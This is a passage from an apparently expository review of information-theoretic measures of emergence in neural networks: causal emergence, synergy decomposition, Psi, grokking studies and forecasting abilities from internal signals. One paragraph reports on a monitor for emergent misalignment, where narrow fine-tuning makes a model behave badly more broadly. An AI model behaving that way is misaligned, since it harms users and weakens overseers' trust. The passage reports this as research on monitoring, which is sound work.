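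Merging the first three states into one leaves a system with two states, each of which always leads to itself. H(E) is then 1 bit and no uncertainty remains about which state comes next, so the effective information is 1 bit. Hoel and colleagues call the gain of 0.19 bits causal emergence.

A description can gain information by leaving out detail that is only noise. Here, the discarded detail is noise because knowing which of the three states the system is in doesn't help to predict what it will do next. Hoel compares the effect to how a good code reduces errors on a noisy channel. If every state leads with certainty to a different next state, there is no noise to remove, so merging states brings no gain.

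### The choice of interventions

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object that the equal weighting of states is extraneous to the system. This weighting accounts for the entire gain in the four-state example. The experimenter starts the system in one of the first three states 75% of the time in the detailed calculation, but only 50% of the time after the merger. If the detailed calculation instead gives each of the first three states a weight of one sixth and the fourth a weight of one half, it also yields exactly 1 bit. If the first three states together get 75% of the weight in both descriptions, both yield 0.81 bits. In general, merging states can't increase the mutual information if the interventions are the same at both levels.

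Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, accept that the overall gain in effective information disappears when they weight states by how often the system visits them. But they argue that these frequencies are the wrong basis for judging causes, since a light switch's power over a bulb shouldn't depend on how often someone uses it. Weighting all states equally also gives absurd results, such as counting the Queen of England's failure to water your plant as a cause of its death equal to that of the friend who forgot to water it. They prefer a compromise that considers only states close to the actual one.

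Comolatti and Hoel also calculated about a dozen measures of causation, drawn from philosophy, psychology and other fields, for a model with 16 states. For every measure and all three ways of weighting the states, they found cases in which the coarse description scored higher, except for average effective information when the states were weighted by observed frequency. So the effect does not depend on one formula. However, they also show that the measures are closely related, since nearly all of them combine how reliably a cause produces its effect with how rarely the effect occurs without it.

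### Causal Emergence 2.0

In his revised theory, Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, stops using effective information as the test and builds directly on these two ingredients. One version of the score adds two quantities and subtracts 1:

- Determinism, 1 − H(E|C)/log₂ n, is highest when each state has only one possible effect.
- Specificity, H(E)/log₂ n, is highest when the effects are spread evenly over all the states.

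The result equals EI/log₂ n, so it ranges from 0 to 1 for any number of states n. For the four-state system, it is about 0.41 with all four states kept separate, 0.58 after merging two of the three random states, and 1 after merging all three. Hoel credits each level of description with the increase it adds, here 0.17 and 0.42, and the total of 0.59 is the degree of causal emergence. The original theory kept only the level with the most effective information, whereas the new one allows several levels to contribute, although most possible levels add nothing. Under the new theory, a system is more complex if the contributions are spread over many levels.

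The revision also detects emergence in cases where the original detected none. Suppose eight states form two groups of four, and the system moves at random within whichever group it is in. Merging each group into a single state leaves the effective information at 1 bit but raises the new score from 0.33 to 1.

Hoel argues that the revised theory no longer depends on equal weighting, because gains appear even with observed frequencies at both levels. The four-state system also shows a gain when the weights match, with its score rising from 0.41 to 0.81 under the original weights. But both descriptions carry the same 0.81 bits about what happens next, and the score rises only because the divisor, log₂ n, falls from 2 to 1. The merged description is therefore more compact but no more informative. That may be a good reason to prefer it, but saying that a description is more compact is a weaker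 claim than saying that the whole exceeds its parts.

Hoel's method follows a single path from the detailed description to the coarsest useful one. Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, extend it to all groupings of states and find that usually only a small subset of them contributes. Listing every grouping soon becomes impossible as the number of states grows. Eight states have 4,140 groupings, and a network of 20 on–off units has over a million states.

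### Ambiguous summaries

Eberhardt and Lee raise two further problems. One is that an intervention on a merged state can be ambiguous. Suppose state 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 to state 3, and state 3 to itself, and a researcher merges states 1 and 2 into a group, G. The effect of putting the system into G then depends on which state it enters. From state 1 it stays in G for another step, while from state 2 it leaves at once. Averaging the two gives a 50% chance of leaving, which is wrong for both states.

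The other problem is that the order of operations matters. After two steps, the system is certain to be in state 3, whether it started in state 1 or state 2. But a researcher who merges those two starting states first, and then applies the averaged 50% chance twice, will calculate only a 75% chance.

Hoel doesn't respond to these two points directly, but his 2025 method would reject this grouping. It keeps a coarse description only if that description matches the detailed one over five steps from every starting state. This requirement deals with the clearest cases of ambiguity, but it also excludes any summary that is only approximately right, as the summaries in a trained network could well be.

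### A new cause or a better description?

The philosopher Joe Dewhurst doubts that merging states reveals new causes. In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* (Dewhurst, 2020), he points out that nobody can intervene on a merged state without also intervening on the detailed states beneath it, and that merging changes only the description of the system. Hoel's measure may identify the description that best supports prediction and control, but Dewhurst argues that this gives no reason to think the coarse level has causal powers of its own. He would call the result a "real pattern", Daniel Dennett's term for a regularity that can be described more efficiently at a higher level.

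Hoel accepts that the coarse level reduces fully to the detailed one, but insists that the gain in certainty does not. This doesn't really answer Dewhurst, who disputed only what the gain means. *Consilience in Causation* (2025), the later version of Comolatti and Hoel's paper, comes closer to his position. In it, the measure determines whether a higher score means more causal work, more information or a better explanation.

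Dewhurst's weaker reading may be enough for an internal criterion of emergence in networks. Krakauer and colleagues ask for summary variables that predict what a network does, but don't require them to have powers that the weights and activations lack. A more practical difficulty is that a trained network normally computes the same activations for the same input. Any gain would then have to come from different internal states leading to the same result, not from random noise.

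### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

The second theory starts from partial information decomposition, a framework that Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010. The framework divides the information that several parts carry about a target according to which parts carry it. Information is unique if only one part carries it, redundant if several parts each carry it, and synergistic if it is available only from several parts together. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, want AI researchers to adopt this framework as a common standard.

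Each kind has a simple pure case with two parts and a target of one random bit. The numbers are bits of information about the target.

| Set-up | First part alone | Second part alone | Both | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target copies the first part, and the second is unrelated | 1 | 0 | 1 | Unique |
| Both parts are copies of the target | 1 | 1 | 1 | Redundant |
| The parts are independent random bits, and the target is 1 if they differ | 0 | 0 | 1 | Synergistic |

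The last row is the exclusive-or function. Either bit alone leaves the target completely uncertain, but the two together determine it.

Most real cases are mixtures. For parts X₁ and X₂ and a target Y,

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn,

where Red + Un₁ is the information in the first part alone and Red + Un₂ the information in the second alone. That makes three equations with four unknowns, so ordinary mutual information can't determine the answer. Researchers have to add a definition of one of the terms. A common choice is minimum mutual information, which sets the redundancy equal to the smaller of the two single-part values.

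The carry in column addition is one such mixture. For two random digits, each alone provides about 0.28 bits of information about whether their sum is 10 or more, while the two together provide 0.99. At least 0.42 of those bits must therefore be synergistic, however one defines redundancy.

Integrated information decomposition extends the method to change over time by dividing up the information at both an earlier and a later moment. With two parts, there are four kinds of information at each moment, which makes 16 combinations. If only part A holds a bit now and only part B holds it later, the bit has moved from A to B. If neither part predicts anything alone, but whether they match now determines whether they will match later, the system has preserved synergistic information.

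A full decomposition becomes impractical as the number of parts grows, with 18 terms for three parts and more than 7.8 million for six. One alternative is to analyse every pair and combine the results, but this misses any synergy that needs three or more parts. For example, if a target depends on whether three random bits contain an odd number of ones, no pair of bits gives any information about it.

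Another alternative is the O-information, which reduces the balance to a single number:

Ω = (n − 2)H(X) + Σ [H(Xᵢ) − H(X₋ᵢ)].

Here X stands for all n variables and X₋ᵢ for all of them except the ith. Three copies of a random bit give +1 because redundancy dominates, while two random bits and their exclusive-or give −1 because synergy dominates. If three variables each hold one bit from each arrangement, the total is 0, so a score of zero doesn't rule out synergy.

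### Psi

Rosas and colleagues proposed a more direct test in 2020. A researcher chooses a summary V of the whole system and compares how well it predicts its own future with how well the parts predict it:

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V later).

The sum covers all n parts. If Ψ is positive, the summary contains predictive information that the separate parts can't account for.

Suppose two bits change at random from moment to moment, but whether they match never changes. Let V record whether they match. V predicts its own next value perfectly, which gives 1 bit of information, while neither bit alone gives any information about that value, so Ψ = 1.

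A negative result is much harder to interpret, because the formula can subtract the same information more than once. Suppose n parts are all copies of one random bit that never changes after the start, and the summary V is that bit. V's current value gives 1 bit of information about its future value, but so does each part, so Ψ = 1 − n. Ten parts hold only 1 bit between them, but the formula subtracts that bit ten times, so Ψ is −9.

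This can hide real synergy. Give each of the ten parts a second bit that changes at random, except that the parity of the ten second bits (whether they contain an odd or even number of ones) never changes. Let V consist of the shared bit and this parity. V now carries 2 bits of information about its own future, one of which is purely synergistic, but Ψ is 2 − 10 = −8.

*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by adding back what the formula subtracts too many times. The first correction adds n − 1 times the information that all the parts share. In the last example this is 9 bits, which brings the total to the correct value of 1. Later corrections deal with information that smaller groups of parts share.

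They tested the correction on Reynolds's simulated flocks, using ten birds and taking the flock's centre as the summary. When the birds did not avoid one another, they circled in a rigid formation, and Ψ averaged −1.39. The first correction raised it to 0.66. In a looser, more natural-looking flock, Ψ was 0.63 before the correction and 0.78 after it. In real schools of ten fish, the average rose from −0.01, which would suggest no emergence, to 0.98.

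After all the corrections, the rigid formation scored higher than the natural-looking flock. Sas and colleagues describe this as emergence driven by redundancy, which fits poorly with a theory that identifies emergence with synergy.

### Should claims about AI require synergy?

Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task. They apply this rule to components of language models, groups of AI agents, and people working with AI. They argue that, unlike the score-based definition, it doesn't depend on how anyone scores performance. One testable prediction is that the O-information in a grokking network will switch from positive to negative as accuracy on new examples jumps. They would count a smooth drift as evidence against their account.

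In this formulation, synergy is necessary for emergence but not sufficient. That is sensible, because a single exclusive-or gate has a full bit of synergy, and nobody would say it has an emergent ability. Yet Riedl and Rosas treat positive scores as confirming emergence in groups of AI agents. They use synergy even more broadly for people working with AI, counting cases where an AI system only reminds someone of a fact the person already knows, because the fact gets into the answer only when both are involved.

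They respond to four alternatives:

- **Simpler measures, such as mutual information, might be enough.** They agree that these are useful and don't want to replace them, but note that mutual information can't separate synergy from redundancy.
- **O-information or integrated information might work just as well.** They accept both as practical summaries, and argue that researchers still need the distinction between synergy and redundancy to interpret them.
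- **Other frameworks already describe interactions among many parts.** Riedl and Rosas reply that these frameworks, which include causal abstraction and higher-order networks, don't identify what kind of information an interaction carries about a target.
- **Networks, teams of agents and human–AI pairs might have nothing in common.** They regard this as an empirical question that their predictions can help to settle.

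The first two replies are reasonable, but they weaken the proposal. If decomposition is mainly a vocabulary for interpreting other measures, it can't by itself supply the precise, falsifiable criterion that Riedl and Rosas promise.

Hoel has a different objection, that mutual information depends on the data as well as on the system. If a ring of gates, each copying the one before, always starts in the same state, the mutual information is zero, although each gate completely controls the next. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that synergy in observed data doesn't establish causation, and recommend experiments such as removing components. Hoel's theory imposes states that the system might never enter, while a decomposition of observed data can miss causes that never varied in the data.

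### What counts as a part?

Researchers must choose what counts as a part, because the mathematics leaves this open, and their choice can reverse the result. The carry is partly synergistic if the parts are the two digits. But suppose a network computes the carry and stores a full copy in each of 100 neurons. If the parts are the neurons, the information is entirely redundant. The network would fail a test for synergy among its neurons, even though the carry is the kind of summary variable that Krakauer and colleagues want to find.

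In a language model, the parts could be neurons, attention heads, whole layers or experts (subnetworks that each handle some of the tokens). Riedl and Rosas start from the view that transformers form representations that can't be reduced to single neurons. If that is right, synergy between neurons may show only that neurons are the wrong units. Suppose A and B are two random bits, and the target is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. With A and B as the parts, the information about the target is purely synergistic. But A and whether B differs from A describe the same system just as completely. The second of these new parts is identical to the target, so the synergy becomes unique information even though the system hasn't changed.

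Neurons would be a more natural choice of parts if each had one main function. Otherwise, researchers need separate evidence to justify the parts they choose. Riedl and Rosas recommend repeating the analysis with at least one other kind of part.

### The target and the time step

The choice of target or summary can create synergy even when the parts never interact. Suppose ten independent random bits never change, and let V record whether the number of ones is odd. V's current value perfectly predicts its future value, and no single bit predicts it, so Ψ = 1. Riedl and Rosas warn that when the parts' contributions add up to almost nothing, as they do here, a positive Ψ may reflect the summary more than the system.

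The result also depends on the time step. If the process repeats 0, 1, random bit and the observer doesn't know where in the pattern it started, one symbol provides about 0.08 bits about the next symbol but 0.35 bits about the symbol three places later, where the pattern repeats. In a language model, a time step could run from one layer to the next or from one token to the next, and these are different questions. Riedl and Rosas ask researchers to report results for at least two time steps.

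### The redundancy measure

Different definitions give different amounts of synergy for the same system. Suppose a target is 1 only if two independent random bits are both 1. The synergy is 0.5 bits under the minimum mutual information definition. Riedl and Rosas also describe a definition based on privacy, which measures how much one can reveal about the target without revealing anything about either part. The synergy is 0.31 bits under that definition.

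Minimum mutual information can even report synergy where there seems to be none. If the target is simply a list of two independent bits, each part should contribute one unique bit. But both single-part values are 1, so the formula sets the redundancy to 1 bit. The total is 2 bits, and the remaining bit has to count as synergy. Riedl and Rosas note that minimum mutual information is an upper limit on redundancy. It must therefore be an upper limit on synergy as well, since

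Syn = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − I(X₁; Y) − I(X₂; Y) + Red.

This definition makes a requirement of positive synergy easier to meet, and the leading studies of language models, AI agents and flocks all use it.

Minimum mutual information can also undermine the correction to Ψ. Take ten independent bits that never change, and let V be the whole list. V accounts for 10 bits, and so do the parts together, so Ψ is correctly 0. But the smallest value for any single part is 1 bit, so the first correction adds 9 bits of apparent emergence. Minimum mutual information is better suited to variables with bell-shaped distributions, where it often agrees with other definitions, so the flocking results may be sound. Neural activations can have very different distributions, so a positive result on them needs checking with a second definition.

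### The estimator

Even with every definition settled, researchers must estimate the quantities from a limited sample, and chance patterns make mutual information look larger than it is. Suppose two parts and a target are unrelated and each takes ten values equally often. With 10,000 samples, a simple estimate gives about 0.006 bits for each part alone but 0.06 bits for the two together, because the pair has 100 possible values that can match the target by chance. Nearly all of this false information counts as synergy.

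Riedl and Rosas recommend correcting for this bias, testing the software on simple gates with known answers, and comparing each result with shuffled data. Measurements over time should be shuffled in whole blocks because successive values are often similar. Shuffling them one by one would destroy that similarity too, so an ordinary trend could pass for synergy.

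## What have information measures found in trained networks?

In several language models, measured synergy between attention heads is higher in the middle layers than near the input or output. In smaller networks, synergy changes during training, but studies differ on whether it rises or falls. No study has yet shown synergy changing as a language model acquires a particular ability.

### Synergy in the middle layers

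*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) studied attention heads in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, and experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite. The researchers gave each model 60 prompts, ranging from grammar corrections to short stories, and recorded its heads while it wrote 100 tokens in reply. They kept only the length of the vector each head output at each token, which gave a series of 100 numbers per head for each prompt.

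For each pair of heads, they then used integrated information decomposition to split the information that the pair's current sizes provide about its sizes at the next token into 16 terms. They kept two of these, the information that is synergistic at both moments and the information that is redundant at both. They averaged each term over all of a head's pairs, ranked the heads on each average, and subtracted one rank from the other.

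In every model, the heads or experts in the middle layers ranked as most synergistic on average. This pattern was absent from Pythia-1B's earliest checkpoints and formed gradually during training, so the transformer architecture alone does not produce it. The researchers compare the pattern to one in the human brain, where earlier work with similar methods found mostly redundancy in sensory and motor regions and more synergy in regions involved in complex thought.

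Ranks don't show how large the differences are, because some heads will rank highest even if synergy barely varies. To compare models, the researchers also rescaled each model's curve to run from 0 to 1, so the curves show where synergy is relatively high but not how much of it there is.

### What the size of a head's output can show

Vectors of the same length can point in different directions. For example, (3, 4) and (4, −3) both have length 5 but are at right angles. A head that copies "Athens" at one token and "Cairo" at another could likewise give the same reading both times. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that using length is a simplification and that they left out the MLP layers, which hold many of a model's parameters.

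Comparing heads in pairs creates a less obvious problem. Suppose two heads are independent, but the size of each one's output tends to persist, so that each carries 0.5 bits about its own next value. Neither helps to predict the other, so there should be no synergy. But under minimum mutual information, the definition of redundancy that Riedl and Rosas say the study used, the pair scores 1 bit of persistent synergy and no persistent redundancy. Negative terms elsewhere in the decomposition keep the total at 1 bit. The same fault makes a list of two independent bits look synergistic, and here the target is always a list of both heads' next values.

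A high score could therefore mean that the heads in the middle layers have steady outputs that vary independently of one another. That would still be a learned difference between layers, but almost the opposite of integration. Researchers could check this by pairing one head's record from one answer with another head's record from a different answer. Any remaining synergy would have to come from steadiness, since the two heads were not processing the same text. Riedl and Rosas accept the study's conclusions, but they write in their own guidelines that pairwise scores for circuits need a baseline of this general kind.

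*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) scores pairs of heads with the same two terms, so the same doubt could apply to it, although it subtracts the amounts instead of the ranks. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) finds redundancy within groups of three heads in the first layers of GPT-2 and BERT. This result fits the claim about early layers, but the paper does not test the claim about middle layers.

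### Disturbing and retraining the heads

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also switched off heads one after another. Doing this in order from most to least synergistic changed the models' next-token probabilities more than doing it in random order. They then added random noise to a quarter of the heads and tested the models on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Accuracy fell most when they added noise to the most synergistic quarter and least when they added it to the most redundant quarter.

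These experiments show that the ranking picks out heads the models rely on, but not that the models rely on them because of synergy. The most synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, while the random ones came from the whole network, so the comparison can't separate the effect of synergy from that of position. Random heads from the same layers would be a better control. Heads that are steady and independent of each other could also produce this result, because heads that vary independently are more likely to have different functions, while heads whose outputs rise and fall together may be able to replace one another.

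In the last experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, updating only half of its heads. They compared the most synergistic half, the most redundant half and a random half, with five training runs for each. Under reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half gave the highest MATH scores, with an effect size of about 1.4 over random heads and 5.0 over redundant ones. Under supervised training on worked solutions, the three groups did not differ significantly.

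An effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread between runs. If runs of the same kind differed by about half a percentage point, an effect size of 5.0 would mean a gain of 2.5 points. With five runs per group, the effect size of 1.4 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from roughly 0 to 2.8. The researchers took each reinforcement-learning run's best score from six checkpoints, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate more. This is unlikely to explain the large gap between synergistic and redundant heads.

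They suggest that synergy matters only under reinforcement learning because, according to earlier work, reinforcement learning encourages generalisation while supervised training encourages memorisation. But the two kinds of training also used different problems, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

### Grokking: the predicted and observed directions

Riedl and Rosas expect a grokking network to shift from redundancy to synergy when it generalises. They reason that gradient descent gets little signal when the answer depends on several inputs jointly, as with exclusive-or. They also predict that penalising synergy during training would delay generalisation without affecting memorisation, and cite an earlier grokking experiment as partial support.

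For *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024), Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo trained a network with one hidden layer of 250 neurons on addition modulo 97. They gave it 40% of the possible sums and repeated the training with five random seeds. To make O-information manageable to calculate, they merged similar neurons into ten clusters. They then calculated it for every combination of clusters, about 1,000 in all, and recorded the most negative value as the network's synergy and the most positive as its redundancy.

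At the start of training, redundancy was high and synergy was low. Synergy then peaked before the network could solve new sums. With strong weight decay, the network generalised directly after this peak, while with weak weight decay both quantities first fell and then rose again. As accuracy on new sums climbed, synergy fell and redundancy increased. Networks with extreme weight decay had lower synergy and never grokked, so Clauw and colleagues suggest that an early peak might predict grokking. They say this needs testing on more models and with proper statistics.

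Clauw and colleagues also trained the high-synergy neurons alone, with all the others set to zero. Under strong weight decay, this smaller network grokked in fewer epochs than the full one. However, they report that in the networks with a clear synergy peak, the high-synergy neurons did not differ much from the remaining neurons trained alone in the same way, so this is weak evidence that the high-synergy neurons were special. They call the findings preliminary and note that the network and task were very simple, that the clustering may miss some of the structure, and that the optimiser may have affected the results. They had not yet tested whether suppressing synergy prevents grokking.

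In *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking*, Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues (2025) trained a tensor network, a type of model from quantum physics made of a chain of small arrays of numbers, to classify 6×6-pixel pictures of dresses, sneakers and bags. The O-information of its three output scores was strongly negative at first and jumped to positive after eight or nine training sweeps, around the time that test accuracy improved. A second network, trained to identify crops from satellite data, overfitted its training set, and its O-information stayed negative.

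| Work | What the O-information covers | Before test accuracy rises | As it rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riedl and Rosas (prediction) | The hidden representation | Redundancy | Synergy |
| Clauw and colleagues | The most synergistic and most redundant groups of neurons | Synergy peaks | Synergy falls and redundancy rises |
| Pomarico and colleagues | Three output scores | Synergy | Redundancy |

In both experiments, therefore, the change at the moment of generalisation was the opposite of the one predicted. Clauw and colleagues did find synergy replacing redundancy, as predicted, but too early. The redundancy at the end is perhaps unsurprising. If the network learned to add angles on a circle, as similar networks do, it probably used only a few frequencies, and many of its 250 neurons would have carried the same ones.

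Neither experiment tests the prediction properly. The prediction concerns the balance in the whole hidden layer, but Clauw and colleagues recorded the two extremes among many groups of neurons, and these extremes can rise together. The tensor network may not have grokked in the usual sense, since it never classified more than about 70% of its training pictures correctly and it recognised fewer than 10% of the bags in the test set.

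The sign of the O-information is also a poor guide to whether a classifier has learned. Pomarico and colleagues interpret a positive value as a signature of successful learning, but a perfect classifier can have a negative value, which indicates synergy. If three classes are equally common and the classifier gives the right class a score of 1 and the other two a score of 0, the O-information of its scores is about −0.42 bits.

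### Psi in reservoir networks

A reservoir is a recurrent network with fixed random weights, and only the layers that read from it are trained. Reservoirs are convenient for measuring Ψ because any change in Ψ must come from the summary and not from the units.

Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, attached a narrow layer, or bottleneck, to a reservoir of 500 units and had the network predict the next step of a time series. Each step consisted of ten numbers generated by a system with only three underlying variables, such as the Lorenz equations, a standard example of chaos. The researchers rotated the three-variable system into the ten-number space at random, then tested the network on new rotations and on systems it had not been trained on.

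The network did well on both tests with the bottleneck but failed both without it, even though it still fitted the training data. This intervention removed the only part of the network trained by backpropagation, so it does not isolate the effect of compression. Widening the bottleneck improved prediction up to a width of ten, although the activity inside it still occupied about three dimensions.

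To calculate Ψ, Rajpal and Goodman used the bottleneck's three main directions of variation as the summary and the reservoir's units as the parts. Ψ fell early in training and then rose, while the prediction error fell steadily. After adjusting for differences between the systems, they found lower errors in networks whose summaries predicted themselves well. At a given level of self-prediction, errors were also lower in networks whose individual units predicted the summary poorly. These are correlations, and the paper leaves open whether an emergent representation is necessary for generalisation. Harder tasks produced higher Ψ and larger errors, so a high Ψ does not by itself indicate good performance.

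They found a similar dip and rise in recordings from eight rats learning a maze. The summary in that case came from a small network they had trained to decode the rats' movements, so the result is not direct evidence about a representation the rats' brains used.

Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, returned to the reservoir to separate two kinds of compression. Compression of states means that a summary of the network's activity predicts its own future better than the units do, which they again measured with Ψ. Compression of parameters means that networks with different settings arrive at the same representation. For this they used

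Λ = 1 − I(θ; F(V)) / I(θ; F(X)),

where θ is the network's settings, F(V) is how much the representation reveals about the true state of the system, and F(X) summarises the activity of the reservoir. If the reservoir's activity gives 2 bits about the settings and the representation gives 0.5, Λ is 0.75. At Λ = 1, the representation reveals nothing about which network produced it.

They trained each reservoir under 100 combinations of settings, such as how strongly it responds to its input, and repeated this in 20 groups of networks. On the training systems, Λ rose from about 0.78 to 0.96 and was halfway there by about epoch 8. Ψ reached its lowest point by about epoch 10 and was halfway through its later rise by about epoch 40. The networks thus became similar to one another well before Ψ recovered.

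Two control experiments used training targets that were either scrambled in order or taken from a different sequence. Ψ still dipped but never recovered, and Λ levelled off at about 0.85. This is good evidence that the early changes happen whatever the network is learning, while the later ones need a pattern in time that it can learn. But the experiments manipulated the training data rather than Ψ itself, so they don't show that a higher Ψ improves prediction.

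Ψ was negative throughout, even with a correction for information that pairs of units share. A negative value doesn't rule out emergence, especially with 500 overlapping units, but the network never met the formal test for it. By the end of training, Ψ was about 115 nats higher with the true targets than with the scrambled ones (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Very little of this difference can have come from the summary predicting itself better, because even a tenfold reduction in the error of each of its three components would add only about 7 nats. Nearly all of it must have come from the units individually becoming less informative about the summary's future or from an increase in the correction for shared information.

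*Evolving reservoir computers reveals bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics* (2024) comes closer to intervening on emergence itself. It reports that emergence and predictive performance causally affect each other in reservoir computers that forecast changes in an environment. It is not yet known when optimising a network for emergence also helps it in unfamiliar environments.

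### Reward in simulated agents

In *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, Pigozzi and Levin (2026) asked whether emergence early in training predicts how well a reinforcement learning agent will eventually perform. They trained 40 agents in each of six environments, which ranged from balancing a pendulum to surviving in Crafter, a two-dimensional game like Minecraft. Each set of 40 covered two learning algorithms and two network designs. They divided the 64 units of each agent's hidden layer into two groups, averaged the activity in each group, and measured what the two averages together predicted about the future that neither predicted alone.

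Emergence measured during the first 20% of training predicted final reward better than any one of five standard measures, including the size of the activations and their effective dimension. The standard measures combined predicted it better than emergence in four environments, about as well in one and worse in one. Adding emergence to the combination improved the predictions in three environments and did not worsen them in the others.

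The standard measures omit an obvious competing predictor, the reward the agent was already earning at that stage. A predictor could also do well partly by identifying which algorithm had trained an agent, if one algorithm usually earned more. The long-term relationship between emergence and reward was positive in five environments but strongly negative in Crafter, the most complex one. All the results are correlations, and Pigozzi and Levin state that their results can't establish whether emergence drives learning.

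### Language models and particular abilities

One experiment described by Riedl and Rosas connects synergy to a task that language models perform, but the synergy is between models. Groups of ten agents each proposed a number, and the total had to match a hidden target. The agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Ψ was positive when the summary was the group's error. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted a group's success, but the combination did. The experimenter randomly assigned groups to different prompts, and telling agents to think about what the others might do made their collective behaviour more stable. The link between synergy and success is still a correlation, and it gives no evidence about structure inside any one model.

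Within a single model, the closest result comes from Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, who found that adding noise to synergistic heads lowered accuracy on MATH. But MATH covers many different skills, and they ran this test on finished models. They also tracked synergy during Pythia-1B's training, but compared it with the number of training steps rather than the model's score on any task.

Continuing a repeated sequence would be a better test case, because researchers already know which heads are responsible and roughly when they form. The measure Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used would probably miss the connection between these heads. It compares each token only with the next, but a previous-token head acts when a word first appears, and the induction head uses its output when the text repeats, perhaps hundreds of tokens later. The measure also uses the length of a vector, which may not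 show which word the first head passed to the second.

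## Can internal measurements forecast an ability before it appears?

Internal measurements can forecast at least one ability (continuing a repeated sequence) in small transformers trained on artificial languages. In a 2026 study, the growth of one kind of attention head predicted this ability about 1,000 training steps before it appeared, and the forecasts passed tests whose rules the researcher had fixed in advance. For most other internal signals, researchers have shown only that the signal changed before the ability appeared in completed training runs.

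### What a forecast needs

A signal can come before an ability without predicting it. For example, every network reaches step 1,000 before it learns a task that takes 5,000 steps, but reaching step 1,000 doesn't predict that it will learn the task. A forecast has to name an event, such as accuracy passing 50%, and say in advance when it will happen, with a range of error. A forecasting method also needs a known false-alarm rate, which is the share of runs without the ability in which the method predicted it. Measuring that rate takes runs in which the ability never appears, because a method that predicts the ability in every run would look perfect if the ability appeared in all of them.

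Few internal signals meet this standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that nearly all the evidence for early warnings is retrospective, including that from the local learning coefficient. Restricted loss, which tracked the addition circuit during grokking, is a typical case. To calculate it, researchers need to know which five frequencies the network will eventually use, and they learned that from the finished network.

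A monitor can detect a problem well, with few false alarms, and still rarely give advance warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tests a monitor for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly much more widely. The monitor's false-positive rate was 2.0%. But in the 24 runs where both the monitor and the behaviour crossed the danger threshold, the monitor crossed it at the same step 16 times, earlier four times and later four times.

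### Thirty networks that differ only in their seed

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in random seed, on an artificial language full of repeated passages. Howe wanted to forecast when each network would start copying, defined as the point where repetition lowered the loss by at least 2 at two checks in a row. A drop of 2 makes the right token about seven times as probable. The networks reached this point between training steps 5,650 and 7,400.

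The alarm went off when a head in the first layer scored at least 0.10 for attending to the previous token. This previous-token head is the first part of the induction circuit. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the network began to copy, or about 15% of the training up to that point. The networks began to copy in almost the same order as their alarms went off (a rank correlation of 0.977).

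Howe used half the networks to work out an error range of 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. Copying began within that range in all 15 of the other networks. The range is 300 steps wide. Without the alarm, a range would have to be 1,750 steps wide to cover all 30 networks.

An alarm based on the training loss ranked the networks equally well, but its median lead was 50 steps, so it mostly detected a change that was already under way. Howe reports the lead only for the best loss threshold. A looser threshold would have triggered the alarm earlier, perhaps with a worse ranking. The networks' first weak signs of copying did not help predict the timing.

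The head gives an earlier warning because it starts to grow while it still has little effect on the network's predictions, whereas the loss drops steeply only once the whole circuit works. The head did not form in networks trained on a version of the language without repetition, though Howe had expected it to. This fits the explanation that the parts of an induction circuit strengthen one another, since the head apparently grew only where a later head could use it. The head's growth is therefore probably an early stage of the circuit's own growth, which would explain why it predicts the timing so well.

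### Blocked runs and blind tests

To measure false alarms, Howe trained networks that could not learn to copy. Ten were trained on data without repetition, and five had only one layer, too few to form the circuit. Another three came from the first blind test. The method produced no false alarms in any of the 18. That is encouraging, but a method with a true false-alarm rate of 15% would still have about a 5% chance of producing none in 18 runs.

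In the blind tests, Howe published the forecasting rule before training the new networks and scored it once.

| Test | What changed | Forecast range | Copying began within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out seeds | Only the seed | 300 steps | 15 of 15 |
| First blind test | Wider network, less repetition | 300 steps | 10 of 10 |
| Second blind test | A new artificial language | 300 steps | 9 of 10 |
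| Third blind test | A new learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step | 5 of 5 |

The rule changed before the last test because Howe had found that it failed under different training settings. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the start of copying. Across 80 runs with different settings, however, the alarm consistently went off about 84% of the way to the start of copying, so multiplying the alarm step by a fixed factor still gives a working forecast, though a much less precise one. For an alarm at step 5,500, the forecast range is about step 6,100 to step 7,500, nearly as wide as the whole spread among the original 30 networks.

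Howe also designed a language to trigger false alarms. In this language, the previous token helps to predict the next one even without repetition, so a previous-token head is useful on its own. The alarm went off in all ten blocked runs. A combined rule, which also required early signs of copying in the network's output, raised no false alarms there and had a median lead of 1,900 steps. Howe had written down this rule before running the test. Across the whole project, there were no false alarms in 33 blocked runs if the combined rule is used for this language.

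This is the best evidence so far that an internal signal can forecast an ability. It also shows that the same head can form for a different reason, so finding the right circuit isn't enough to forecast the ability.

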